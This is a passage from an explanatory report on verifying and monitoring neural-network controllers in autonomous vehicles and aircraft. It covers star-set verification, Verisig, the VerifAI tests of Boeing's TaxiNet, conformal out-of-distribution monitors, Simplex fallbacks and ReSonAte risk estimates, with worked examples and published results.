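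The calculation goes layer by layer, with the output set of one layer serving as the input set of the next. Computing the weighted sums for a set is fairly easy. The activation function, a simple curve or bent line that each unit applies to its sum, is harder to handle. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero and leaves other values unchanged.

Take a tiny network with one input x between 0 and 1, and the output

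y = ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x).

Suppose any output above 0.7 is unsafe. The simplest method, interval bounds, tracks only the lowest and highest possible values of each quantity.

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| x − 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| ReLU(x − 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 − x | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| ReLU(0.5 − x) | 0 | 0.5 |
| y | 0 | 1 |

The network fails the check because the upper bound of 1 is above the limit of 0.7. But the network is safe, because one of the terms is always zero and so y never exceeds 0.5. For y to reach 1, both terms would have to be 0.5 at once, which would require x to be both 1 and 0. A check based on interval bounds can therefore raise a false alarm, but it never misses an unsafe output, so passing it proves that a network is safe.

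One remedy is to split the range at x = 0.5. The first term is always zero in the lower half, the second is always zero in the upper half, and the bounds on y are 0 and 0.5 in both. The check now passes. However, every unit whose sum could be either positive or negative may need a split like this, and n such units can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. With 20 units that is about a million cases, and with 300 it is about 10⁹⁰. Most of these cases usually can't occur, but it is hard to know in advance how many can.

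### Star sets

Interval bounds fail in the example because they lose the fact that both terms depend on the same x. Vanderbilt's verification tool avoids this by using a different description of a set, as Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) explain in *NNV*. A star set consists of a center c, some directions v₁ to vₘ, and limits on how far one can move along them. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, a paper on the latest version of the tool, define it as all points

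x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ, where Pα ≤ q.

The last part is a list of linear limits on the α's, such as "α₁ is at most 1". When a layer multiplies its input by weights W and adds b, the center c becomes Wc + b and each direction v becomes Wv. The limits on the α's don't change, so this step is exact and takes little computation.

In the example, x is simply α, with α between 0 and 1. The two sums are α − 0.5 and 0.5 − α, so the link between them survives. NNV can then handle ReLU in two ways. The exact method splits the set, as above. The approximate method keeps a single set and gives each ReLU output its own new variable β, confined to a triangle around the bent line. If the unit's sum z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the limits are

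β ≥ 0, β ≥ z, and β ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l).

Here l is −0.5 and u is 0.5, which gives β₁ ≤ α/2 and β₂ ≤ (1 − α)/2. The output is β₁ + β₂, so it is at most α/2 + (1 − α)/2 = 0.5. This bound equals the true maximum, and finding it required no splitting. In a deeper network the triangles admit some values that can't occur, and the excess builds up from layer to layer, so the approximate method still raises false alarms, though fewer of them.

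Tran and colleagues tested the tool on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid colliding with another. Each network has 300 units and five inputs that describe the positions and movements of the two aircraft. Engineers can write specifications directly in terms of these inputs, such as that a network should not output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. For one of the properties tested, 42 networks were safe and three were not.

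| Method | Networks proved safe, of 42 | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Zonotopes, a simpler kind of set | 2 | 3 seconds |
| Approximate stars | 29 | 52 seconds |
| Exact stars | 42 | 1,371 seconds |
| ReluVal, an outside tool | 42 | 416 seconds |
| Reluplex, an outside tool | 42 | 28,454 seconds |

The approximate star method proved far more than the zonotope method and took less than a minute longer. The exact method was about 20 times faster than Reluplex but slower than ReluVal. The exact method's running time ranged from under 2 seconds for one network to almost 400 seconds for another of the same size, so a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify.

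### Putting the network in a vehicle

A proof about a network alone covers only one decision. A vehicle's controller makes a decision, the vehicle moves, and its new position becomes the input to the next decision. Small errors can accumulate over many decisions, so engineers want to prove properties of the whole sequence.

At the University of Pennsylvania, Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018) checked a neural network in *Verisig* by converting it into a hybrid system, the same kind of model used for the vehicle it controls. Engineers often model machines as hybrid systems, which switch between a few modes and follow a different differential equation in each. In a room heated by a heater with a thermostat, for example, the temperature follows one equation while the heater is on and another while it is off, and the thermostat switches between them at set temperatures. Software for bounding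 the behavior of hybrid systems already existed.

Verisig works on networks whose activation function is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve with the formula σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). The slope of this curve at any point is σ(1 − σ), so it depends only on the curve's own value. Ivanov and colleagues used this to replace each unit with a differential equation that runs for one unit of artificial time:

dg/dt = x · g · (1 − g), starting from g = 0.5.

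At t = 1, g equals σ(x). If x is 2, g starts at 0.5, reaches 0.73 halfway through and ends at 0.88.

Each layer of the network becomes one mode. When the clock reaches 1, the system switches to the next mode, calculates the weighted sums for the next layer, resets every g to 0.5 and restarts the clock. After the last layer, the output goes into the equations for the vehicle. The existing program Flow\* can then bound the behavior of the network and the vehicle together. It encloses the true behavior in slightly larger sets, so it can raise false alarms.

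Ivanov and colleagues first tested their method on Mountain Car, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning. A car with a weak engine has to back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. It gets 100 points for reaching the top, minus a penalty for engine effort, and researchers usually call the problem solved if a controller averages at least 90 points over 100 trials. The team tried to prove that their controller, with two hidden layers of 16 units, would score at least 90 from every starting position between −0.6 and −0.4.

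They divided this range into 13 intervals and proved the claim for 12 of them, taking 8 to 24 minutes for each. The proof failed for the interval from −0.6 to −0.59 because the claim is false there. A car that started at −0.6 scored only 88. A controller can score too low from some starting positions and still meet the usual standard, which concerns only the average score.

The second test used a simulated four-rotor drone that had to stay within 0.32 meters of a planned path to avoid obstacles. Ivanov and colleagues proved that it would do so for 30 control steps from any starting point in a square 10 centimeters wide. They had to divide the square into 16 parts, and the computing times add up to about seven and a half hours. The work was slow because the network chose among eight actions at each step, and the program had to follow every sequence of actions that could occur.

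The Verisig paper also compares its method with one that turns the same question about a network into an optimization problem. The other method was faster on networks with few layers, but its running time grew exponentially with the number of layers, while Verisig's grew linearly. The networks tested had up to ten layers of up to 128 units. The paper credits a contract from the Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA but doesn't name the program. The University of Pennsylvania was one of Assured Autonomy's performers.

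Tran and colleagues measured how much these proofs depend on the equations for the vehicle. They trained a small network as an adaptive cruise control, which slows a car when the car in front brakes. At the start, the two cars were about 60 meters apart and the rear car was traveling at about 30 meters per second. The car in front then braked. For the next five seconds, the gap had to stay above 10 meters plus the distance the rear car travels in 1.4 seconds.

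In a simplified, frictionless model of the cars, NNV proved the controller safe as long as the front car was traveling at least 27 meters per second when it started to brake. Tran and colleagues then added a small friction term to the equations and were surprised to find the controller unsafe at every speed they tried. The first proof was still correct, but it applied only to the frictionless model. They had trained the controller on that model, and it had apparently learned to depend on the model's details.

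### VerifAI and Scenic

None of these examples includes a camera. To prove something about a vehicle that steers by camera, an engineer would need equations that turn the vehicle's position, the weather and the light into pixels. A simulator can generate the images, but its code is far too complicated for Flow\* or NNV to compute bounds on its output.

Berkeley's VerifAI searches for failures instead, a process that engineers call falsification. It works in a loop:

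1. An engineer describes the situations of interest, such as the possible weather, times of day and starting positions.
2. VerifAI picks one situation.
3. A simulator runs the whole vehicle, including its learned parts, in that situation.
4. A monitor calculates how close the vehicle came to breaking its specification.
5. VerifAI records the result and uses it to choose the next situation.

The search can be random, or it can focus on situations like those that nearly caused a failure. Engineers describe the situations in Scenic, a programming language for scenes. A Scenic program might specify that it rains in a third of the scenes, and only under certain kinds of cloud. It can also leave some choices to the search. For example, it can draw the colors of two cars at random from a realistic range while VerifAI adjusts the distance between them to try to cause a crash.

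Because the engineer describes scenes instead of pixels, the failures occur in conditions that could plausibly arise, including some that an aircraft will certainly meet, such as clouds. Researchers can often fool an image classifier by slightly changing thousands of pixels in a carefully chosen pattern, but an aircraft is unlikely to meet that pattern on a runway.

### Boeing's taxiing network

Boeing built an experimental system called TaxiNet for Assured Autonomy, and Berkeley tested it with VerifAI. A camera on the aircraft's right wing looks forward. A neural network uses each picture to estimate the aircraft's distance from the runway's centerline and the angle between its heading and that line. A hand-written controller uses these two estimates to steer. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020), written by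 a group that included two Boeing researchers, describes the whole process, from the first failures to the retrained network.

Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 meters of the centerline. Fremont and colleagues wrote this requirement in a logic for statements about time. In many tests, they let the aircraft start up to 8 meters from the centerline and required it to get within 1.5 meters in the first 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of the 30-second run.

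VerifAI turns such a rule into a number, called robustness, that is positive when the aircraft obeys the rule and negative when it doesn't. For Boeing's original rule it is

ρ = 1.5 − (the largest distance from the centerline during the run).

An aircraft that strays 1 meter at its farthest scores 0.5, and one that strays 4 meters scores −2.5. The search can use these scores to identify which of two successful runs came closer to failing.

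Boeing did not tell the Berkeley group which images it had used for training, so the group couldn't guess where the gaps were. The tests ran in the X-Plane flight simulator, where the Scenic program varied the time of day from 6 am to 6 pm, the cloud type, the amount of rain, and the aircraft's starting position and direction. The Berkeley group later trained its own copy of TaxiNet with Boeing's settings and repeated everything. The published numbers come from that copy.

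In more than 4,000 random runs, the aircraft met the requirement only 55.2% of the time and left the runway in 9.1% of the runs.

To find out why, the researchers plotted the results against each condition. The network did badly in the early morning, when the light was dim. It also failed badly when the aircraft started around 1,350 to 1,500 meters down the runway. The airport map shows that another runway crosses this one at about 1,450 meters, and in the simulated pictures the crossing hides both the centerline and the edge markings.

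The effect of clouds was harder to explain. At 8 am, the network did much worse under dark clouds than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did worse under the clear sky. Brightness couldn't be the reason, because the network did very well at noon. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon, and that clouds make the shadow much fainter. When they reran the clear-sky tests with shadows turned off in the simulator, the afternoon failures disappeared.

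They also tested the controller with the aircraft's true position and direction instead of the network's estimates, to find out which part of the system was at fault. The controller passed every test it had previously failed, so all of the failures came from the network.

Next, they retrained the network on the same number of images as before, drawn from the varied scenes in their Scenic program. They chose scenes at random for one version and used a method that spreads the scenes more evenly for another. Both versions worked consistently throughout the day but still had trouble at the crossing. For a third version, the researchers included many more scenes from the crossing and from the start of the runway, another weak spot.

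| Version of TaxiNet | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on random scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread scenes | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra scenes from weak spots | 86% | 0.5% |

The third version rarely left the runway at the crossing, though it still tended to drift several meters from the centerline there. It did worse than the other two on the rest of the runway, perhaps because it was trained on fewer images of those parts. When the researchers instead trained the random-scene version further with extra images of the crossing, its success rate fell from 82% to 73%. Using the same number of extra ordinary images raised the rate to 85%.

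Fremont and colleagues say that a 14% failure rate is not good enough for a safety-critical system, and that TaxiNet was a simple prototype that nobody intended to deploy. The percentages don't estimate how often TaxiNet would fail at a real airport, since many runs started well off the centerline and pointing up to 30 degrees away from it. The diagnosis is more useful than the percentages, because a tester who knew only the success rate would not have suspected the shadow.

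Even 4,000 runs without a failure would have shown, with 95% confidence, only that the system fails less than about once in 1,300 runs in scenes like those in the Scenic program. This estimate uses the formula that Kalra and Paddock applied to road tests. The search also cannot find failures caused by anything X-Plane doesn't draw. The researchers could find the shadow problem because X-Plane happens to draw shadows.

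### Specifying what a camera should see

The main objection to formal methods for perception is that nobody can formally specify "pedestrian" in terms of pixels. The obstacles in the brake-by-wire example pose the same problem. ACAS Xu avoids it because its specifications are rules about distances and speeds, whereas a network that processes camera images receives only pixels.

A partial way around this is to prove a weaker property. The engineer takes a photograph that a person has labeled and proves that the network's answer stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount. Many tests in the yearly competition for verification tools take this form. But such a proof covers only small changes to one photograph, and a network can have this property and still classify poorly. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen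 and colleagues, 2026) describes two image classifiers in the contest that get only about 60% of ordinary test pictures right.

The TaxiNet study shows a better approach, which is to specify what the whole vehicle must do, such as stay within 1.5 meters of the centerline. Because the simulator tracks the aircraft's position, the monitor can check this rule exactly, without a definition of what a centerline looks like in pixels. A misjudged image doesn't count as a failure if the aircraft stays on course.

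The same approach works for pedestrians up to a point. An engineer can require that a car never hit one, and the pedestrians' positions in a simulator are known. But someone has to decide what the simulated pedestrians look like. If none of them uses a wheelchair or carries a large box, the search can't discover that the network fails to recognize such people. A collection of three-dimensional models takes the place of a formula for what a pedestrian looks like. The collection is easier to inspect and extend, but it will never be complete. The reply is therefore much stronger for a runway's centerline, whose position is a number, than for people.

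Some researchers have tried to make proof possible again by replacing the camera with a second neural network that draws pictures. Ladner and colleagues describe one such test, also with an aircraft that taxis by camera. The two networks are joined into one that takes four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centerline, its heading, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The joined network draws the picture, interprets it and gives a steering command. A tool can then try to bound the command for every position in a range. The proof covers only pictures that the second network can draw, so its value depends on how well those pictures match real ones.

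### How large a network can the tools handle?

Thirteen tools took part in the 2026 competition. α,β-CROWN, built by a team from several universities, came first, and Vanderbilt's NNV came fifth. The networks ranged in size from about 100 parameters (adjustable numbers) to 138 million.

| Test in the 2026 competition | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of a simulated drone's controller | 275 | 6 |
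| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 |

These are the problems the organizers set, and a tool may run out of time on many of them. VGG16's size is especially misleading because its test has only 18 questions, and the easiest allow just one pixel to change. Tran and colleagues report that Vanderbilt was already analyzing VGG16 in 2020, so the largest network in the competition is no larger than one researchers were attempting six years earlier. Speed has improved more. Some of the original ACAS Xu proofs took days, and tools in the competition now get 116 seconds for each.

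Several of the networks are simplified versions of what engineers use. The α,β-CROWN team cut its vision transformers down to two or three layers because normal ones are hard to verify. The contest's object detector also has a much smaller core than the original. In the only test on sentences, a language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the tools verify only the tiny network that sorts these lists into two groups, not the language model.

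Verification tools can themselves have bugs. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, and one set of problems contains hidden failures to catch tools that "prove" false claims. An AI coding assistant built most of the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, over two months under the direction of two researchers at Stony Brook University.

For networks too large to bound, researchers increasingly accept a weaker guarantee. NNV now has a mode that runs the network on many sampled inputs and calculates a margin wide enough to contain nearly all of the outputs. A new input drawn in the same way will give an output within that margin with a stated probability. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), this method works better for large networks and inputs but provides only probabilistic guarantees.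 This is a real drawback for safety work because the rare input that causes an accident may be among the few that the guarantee doesn't cover.

Engineers can also make a network easier to verify by changing how they train it. One method calculates interval bounds during training and penalizes the network when those bounds are loose. Galois planned a similar training method for Assured Autonomy, meant to make networks provably correct from the start.

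Researchers have also recently used star sets to check what happens when engineers round a network's weights to fit it on a small computer. Tumlin and colleagues tested this on a network that reads handwritten digits. They let every weight in one layer change by about as much as it would if rounded to 8 bits, and proved that the network would still classify 69 of 100 images safely, with the other 31 undecided. An earlier method could prove safety for only 13.

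### Did the program meet its scaling targets?

Neema's illustrative targets for the design tools rose from 20 dimensions in Phase 1 to 100 in Phase 3, but DARPA does not appear to have published a final measurement to compare with them. DARPA's account of Phase 1 describes successful demonstrations but does not give the number of dimensions. Neema listed scalability among the tasks for Phase 2.

The published proofs cover smaller systems than the program was aiming for. The quadrotor and the cruise control each had six physical dimensions and one learned component, which is below even the Phase 1 goal. Both papers are fairly early, however, and the teams may have handled larger systems by 2022. The comparison also depends on what counts as a dimension. Verisig adds two quantities for every unit in a layer, and Ivanov and colleagues report that Flow\* could handle a few hundred of these quantities.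 If they count as dimensions, the team had passed 100 in the program's first year, although the vehicle itself was no more complicated.

The image classifiers in the competition have thousands of inputs, but each proof about them covers a single decision by a network on its own. Neema wanted proofs about whole vehicles that contain several networks. TaxiNet was closer to a realistic vehicle, but the researchers relied on simulation rather than proof.

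## How can a learning system be kept safe while it runs?

The cruise-control proof held only for cars without friction, and TaxiNet's improved scores apply only to scenes like those the Berkeley group simulated. Neema called such results "conditional evidence". Assured Autonomy funded runtime monitors, which check the conditions during operation, and ways to keep a vehicle safe when a condition is not met.

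### What a monitor can check

The cruise-control proof also required the car in front to stay above a minimum speed, which is easy to check with radar. Friction is harder to measure, but software can use the equations to predict the car's next movement and compare the prediction with what happens. If the equations predict that the brakes will slow the car from 30 to 24 meters per second in one second, and it slows only to 27, the proof no longer applies to this car on this road. According to DARPA, HRL Laboratories built a monitor for the Army's off-road vehicle that measured how far the system deviated from its mathematical model.

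Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace listed four places where a monitor can check for problems. The examples here are for an aircraft that uses a camera to guide its taxiing, as in TaxiNet.

| What the monitor checks | Example of a warning sign |
|---|---|
| The network's inputs | The picture is unlike the training pictures |
| Activity inside the network | Units respond in a pattern that engineers have linked to poor performance |
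| The network's outputs | The estimated position jumps five meters between two pictures |
| The vehicle itself | GPS puts the aircraft near the edge of the runway |

A check on the vehicle itself is the most direct, but it may come too late to prevent an accident. A check on the inputs can give a warning before a bad estimate has moved the aircraft, but it is hard to decide what counts as "unlike the training pictures".

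### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

At Vanderbilt, Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, used conformal prediction, a statistical technique that compares each new input with ordinary examples set aside for the purpose. It works as follows:

1. The engineer chooses a function that scores how strange an input is compared with the training data.
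2. Before the vehicle enters service, the engineer calculates this score for a calibration set, which contains ordinary inputs that were not in the training data.
3. In operation, the monitor calculates the score of each new input.
4. The monitor calculates a p-value, which is roughly the share of calibration scores at least as high as the new one.
5. If the p-value is below a chosen threshold, the monitor raises an alarm.

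Suppose there are 99 calibration pictures, and 2 of them have scores at least as high as the new picture's. Counting the new picture as well, the p-value is

p = (2 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.03.

If the new picture comes from the same conditions as the other 99, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has a 3% chance of being one of the three strangest. A monitor would raise an alarm if its threshold were 0.05 but not if it were 0.01. Cai and Koutsoukos leave the new picture out of the count, which would give 2/99, or about 0.02. Their main experiment used 2,040 calibration pictures, so leaving out one picture makes little difference there.

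The threshold also limits false alarms. An engineer who sets it at 0.05 should get alarms on no more than about 5% of ordinary inputs, however good or bad the strangeness score is. But the method doesn't guarantee that the monitor will catch unfamiliar inputs. If the scores were random numbers, the monitor would still raise false alarms on about 5% of ordinary inputs, but it would miss about 95% of unfamiliar ones.

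The score therefore has to be informative, and the monitor has to calculate it quickly. Comparing each camera picture with thousands of stored ones would take too long, so Cai and Koutsoukos trained a second neural network to do the scoring. They tried two kinds of network. One, an autoencoder, compresses a picture and reconstructs it. It tends to reconstruct unfamiliar pictures badly, so the reconstruction error can serve as the score. The other, a deep SVDD, learns to turn every training picture into a point close to a fixed center, and the score is the new picture's distance from that center.

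A threshold of 0.05 sounds strict, but a camera that takes 20 pictures a second would produce about one false alarm per second. Cai and Koutsoukos avoided this by looking for a run of low p-values. For N p-values, they calculate

M = ∫₀¹ (e · p₁^(e−1)) × … × (e · p_N^(e−1)) de.

The formula is easier to follow if e is fixed at one half, so that each factor is 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.01 then multiplies the total by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 0.81 multiplies it by about 0.56. Ten p-values of 0.01 bring the total to almost 10 million, while one p-value of 0.01 among nine of 0.81 leaves it at about 0.03. The average factor for ordinary inputs is exactly 1, so a very large total is strong evidence that something has changed. The integral averages over every value of e between 0 and 1, so the engineer doesn't have to choose one.

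### Rain and painted lines

Cai and Koutsoukos tested their monitors on a simulated car that started at 90 to 100 kilometers per hour and had to brake for a stopped car about 100 meters ahead. A network used camera pictures to estimate the distance to the stopped car, and a controller trained by reinforcement learning applied the brakes. The simulator has a rain setting from 0 to 100, but the training pictures used only values up to 20. The rain changed how the pictures looked but not how the car handled.

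In light rain, the network's estimates were off by about half a meter on average. In one run with heavier rain, the error reached almost 11 meters and the car crashed. The researchers simulated 200 runs, of which 92 went beyond the rain in the training data. They stopped a run as soon as the monitor raised an alarm.

| Monitor | False alarms (108 ordinary runs) | Missed (92 rainy runs) | Average delay | Running time per picture |
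|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0–2 | 0 | 0.9–1.0 seconds | 19–75 milliseconds |
| Deep SVDD | 0–2 | 0 | 0.6–1.0 seconds | 2.2 milliseconds |

The ranges cover different settings. These are good results, but the test was short. A run took about seven seconds, so 108 ordinary runs amount to less than 13 minutes of driving. A monitor with no false alarms in that time could still average one every five minutes over longer use. The researchers also searched for thresholds that kept the delay short, and they don't mention a separate set of runs for the final test.

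The statistical guarantee also assumes that the order of the inputs carries no information, which isn't true of video because each frame closely resembles the one before it. Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge this problem for the SVDD monitor and rely on a short run of frames. For the autoencoder, they generate several variations of the current picture, so they don't need earlier frames. Other researchers have since worked on the problem directly. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) cites a 2023 conformal detector for data that arrive over time and a 2024 one for data points that depend on each other.

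An unfamiliar input is not always dangerous. In one ordinary run, the autoencoder's p-values fell because it couldn't reconstruct a speed limit sign. In another experiment, the researchers painted black lines on the simulated road to mislead a self-driving car. The monitors detected the lines in all 105 runs, but the car crashed in only 69. Cai and Koutsoukos leave open how to tell the harmless cases from the dangerous ones. A network can also misread a familiar image, and a monitor that measures only familiarity would not detect the error.

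Another Vanderbilt monitor used conformal prediction to check the network's answers as well as its inputs. Boursinos and Koutsoukos (2021), in *Assurance Monitoring of Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems Using Inductive Conformal Prediction*, kept the error rate below a chosen limit while trying to minimize the number of undecided inputs. They tested the method on a wall-following robot, speaker recognition and traffic signs. Leaving a traffic sign undecided is safer than misreading it, but the car still needs a way to respond when that happens.

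### Switching to a simpler controller

An alarm helps only if the vehicle can respond. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a Simplex architecture, in which the learned component controls the vehicle until a monitor detects a problem, and then a simpler, trusted controller takes over.

The main advantage of this design is that engineers don't have to prove anything about the neural network. They only have to show that the monitor detects danger in time, that the switch works, and that the fallback can keep the vehicle safe from the moment it takes over. Cofer relates this to the rules for aviation software, which require evidence that a program does what its requirements specify and nothing else. Engineers can't trace a network's weights to written requirements, so they can't rule out unexpected behavior, but they can try to make sure it never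 affects the aircraft's safety.

A monitor that eventually detects every problem can still be useless at high speed if it detects them too late for the fallback to work. Suppose a car travels at 27 meters per second and its brakes can slow it by 6 meters per second every second. It needs 27² / (2 × 6), or about 61 meters, to stop. If the monitor takes one second to raise an alarm, the car covers another 27 meters before braking. The fallback is therefore safe only if the obstacle is at least 88 meters away when the problem begins.

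For the taxiing aircraft, Collins used three monitors to estimate the distance from the centerline without the network. One used GPS, another used conventional image processing to find the painted line, and a third used the aircraft's measured acceleration. The software chose whichever estimate had the highest confidence. If GPS failed, for example, it could use the painted line, and if both failed, it could rely on acceleration for a while, starting from the last good position. A fourth monitor checked whether the camera picture resembled the training data, which helped determine when the network could regain control.

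The responses were NORMAL, SLOW and HALT. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. It also avoids some unnecessary stops.

### When the fallback is unsafe

Stopping is a good fallback for a car in an empty parking lot, but an aircraft stopped on a runway blocks the next one to land. Collins included "minimize unnecessary stopping on runway" among its safety aims for this demonstration. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so it needs a fallback that can fly it. An underwater vehicle can surface, but only if no ship is above it.

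A fallback can also fail for the same reason as the component it replaces. In one of Vanderbilt's simulated cars, an automatic braking system used radar instead of the camera. This protected it from a dirty lens, but heavy rain also made the radar less reliable, and the fallback failed if the radar failed completely.

Cofer asks in his slides whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the learned component. They often can for the centerline, because GPS and a map can locate it without a neural network. But a backup that has to recognize pedestrians in a picture probably needs another neural network, which would also be hard to verify. Radar can detect an object ahead without identifying it, but then the car may brake for a plastic bag.

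Frequent false alarms can make a vehicle more dangerous. Suppose a car meets dangerous unfamiliar conditions on one trip in 1,000. Its monitor catches every such case but also raises a false alarm on 1% of the other trips, so 1,000 trips produce one real alarm and about ten false ones. If ignoring the real danger would cause a crash one time in ten, the monitor prevents 0.1 crashes on average. If an unnecessary emergency stop causes a crash one time in 50, the false alarms cause 0.2, and the car would be safer without the monitor. A gentler response, such as slowing down, would also make the car safer if it carried much less risk than an emergency stop and still prevented most crashes.

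### Recomputing the risk

A vehicle that only distinguishes "alarm" from "no alarm" can't weigh risks like these against each other. In a dynamic assurance case, software recalculates the confidence in a safety claim as the evidence changes. *ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for doing this, developed at Vanderbilt with support from Assured Autonomy.

ReSonAte starts with a bow-tie diagram, which safety engineers use to show how an ordinary event can turn into an accident. Threats, such as a pedestrian crossing the road or a slow car ahead, are on the left. The middle is the point where control is being lost, which for the simulated car meant approaching an obstacle too fast. The collision is on the right. Barriers between these stages can prevent the next event. The learned controller is a barrier on the left side, and the radar-based braking system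 is one on the right.

Each barrier has a probability of working that depends on current conditions, such as rain, a blurred camera or an alarm from a monitor. The rate of the next event is the rate of the previous one multiplied by the probability that every barrier between them fails:

R(next) = R(previous) × (1 − P(b₁)) × … × (1 − P(bₙ)).

Suppose the car meets two obstacles a minute, the controller handles 90% of them in good conditions, and the braking system prevents 80% of the remaining collisions.

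| Conditions | Controller works | Brakes work | Dangerous approaches per minute | Collisions per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 80% | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Blurred camera | 60% | 80% | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Blurred camera, failed radar | 60% | 0% | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If the assurance case allows at most 0.1 collisions a minute, its claim that the risk is acceptable holds in clear conditions but fails when the camera blurs. The car can then follow a contingency plan, such as stopping. These rates are far too high for a real car, but the calculation is the same for lower rates. ReSonAte can also convert a rate λ into the probability of at least one collision in the next t minutes, 1 − e^(−λt). At 0.16 collisions a minute, the probability of a collision in the next minute is about 15%.

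Hartsell and colleagues estimated the barriers' probabilities from simulations. To test the controller against slow cars, for example, they ran 300 scenes in which that was the only threat. If a blurred camera occurs in n scenes and the controller fails in k of them, they estimate its probability of working as

P = 1 − (k + 1) / (n + 2).

With 39 failures in 98 blurred scenes, this gives 1 − 40/100, or 60%.

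They then checked the predictions against 608 simulated runs, many with bad weather or camera faults. The runs averaged 0.829 collisions a minute. The changing estimates fitted the outcomes considerably better than a constant rate of 0.829, even though that rate was calculated from the outcomes themselves. When ReSonAte predicted more than one collision a minute, it overestimated the danger, which is safer than underestimating it.

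The car's frequent crashes made the test easier, because they provided about 500 collisions to compare with the predictions. A usable car would crash so rarely that 608 runs would probably contain no collisions. Hartsell and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest deliberately sampling more of the rare conditions that cause accidents.

The multiplication also assumes that the barriers fail independently once the listed conditions are known. In clear weather, the controller fails 10% of the time and the brakes 20%, so multiplying gives a 2% chance that both fail. If the model leaves out mud, and mud covers both the camera and the radar, the controller and brakes may fail together, and the true figure could be as high as 10%.

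ReSonAte also ran on a simulated underwater vehicle that followed a pipeline. When one thruster dropped to 60% efficiency, the estimated probability of a collision rose to 0.25. The vehicle then redistributed the work among its thrusters, and the estimate fell to 0.15. This was a single run, and the researchers were still checking such estimates when they published the result. *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024) later used this vehicle's assurance case as a test example. The case is an argument that engineers have reduced each hazard to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", a standard principle in safety engineering, and it includes ReSonAte's changing estimates.

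### How sure is the aircraft of its position?

In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) calculated confidence in the claim that the taxiing aircraft is within 2 meters of the centerline. Their statistical model divides the runway into nine strips and estimates the probability that the aircraft is in each one. It uses the current picture, the network's estimates, the aircraft's previous position, and the output of a monitor for unfamiliar pictures. The confidence in the claim is the sum of the probabilities for the seven strips within the limit. The model also predicts this confidence about two seconds ahead.

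If the model estimates at least a 30% chance that the aircraft is outside the limit, the claim no longer holds. The software translates the confidence into a command to continue, slow down or stop. Engineers chose 30% to balance the risk of running off the runway against that of stopping too often, so the threshold is a judgment rather than a statistical guarantee.

The model was most useful when the network was badly wrong. In simulation, Asaadi and colleagues tested a network trained only in clear weather and compared how often the network and the model detected that the aircraft was outside the limit.

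| Test conditions | Network alone | Model | Good positions the model rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcast, 12:15 pm | 1% | 99% | 20% |
| Clear, 11:45 am | 20% | 80% | 2% |

When it was cloudy, the network almost always estimated that the aircraft was close to the centerline, wherever it was. The model caught nearly all of these errors, but it rejected a fifth of the good positions, which could cause many unnecessary stops. With another network, trained on afternoon pictures, the model made no mistakes in three morning tests. Asaadi and colleagues are "cautiously optimistic" about the model but say their testing was not exhaustive.

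They also propose updating the whole assurance case between missions, not from second to second. A computer needs a number it can act on immediately, but the written argument is meant to convince people, who need time to read and question it.

### The Phase 1 demonstrations

DARPA reported on three demonstrations after the first 18 months. Neema had told Inside Defense that Boeing's equipment for the program included a modified Cessna. In Boeing's live test, the assurance software detected an obstacle while the aircraft was taxiing and steered around it. When something obscured the camera or added noise to its images, the software stopped the aircraft until it could continue safely.

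Collins's part of the work shows most clearly what a monitor can add. To imitate unexpected behavior, its engineers deliberately used a badly trained network, for example one trained only on morning pictures and then run at 4 pm. Their slides and the videos on the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal compare the aircraft with and without the monitors, which step in to keep it safe. Because the engineers chose the defect, the comparison shows that the intervention works, but not that the monitors would catch a defect nobody had thought of.

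The Army's MRZR used lidar, which measures distances with laser light. HRL's network sorted the measurements into "ground" and "not ground" so that the vehicle could find obstacles and drive around them. Before the drive, HRL had used its tools to calculate which situations might make the system behave dangerously, and then confirmed in simulation that they did. Engineers can use this kind of analysis to design monitors that watch for those situations while the system runs.

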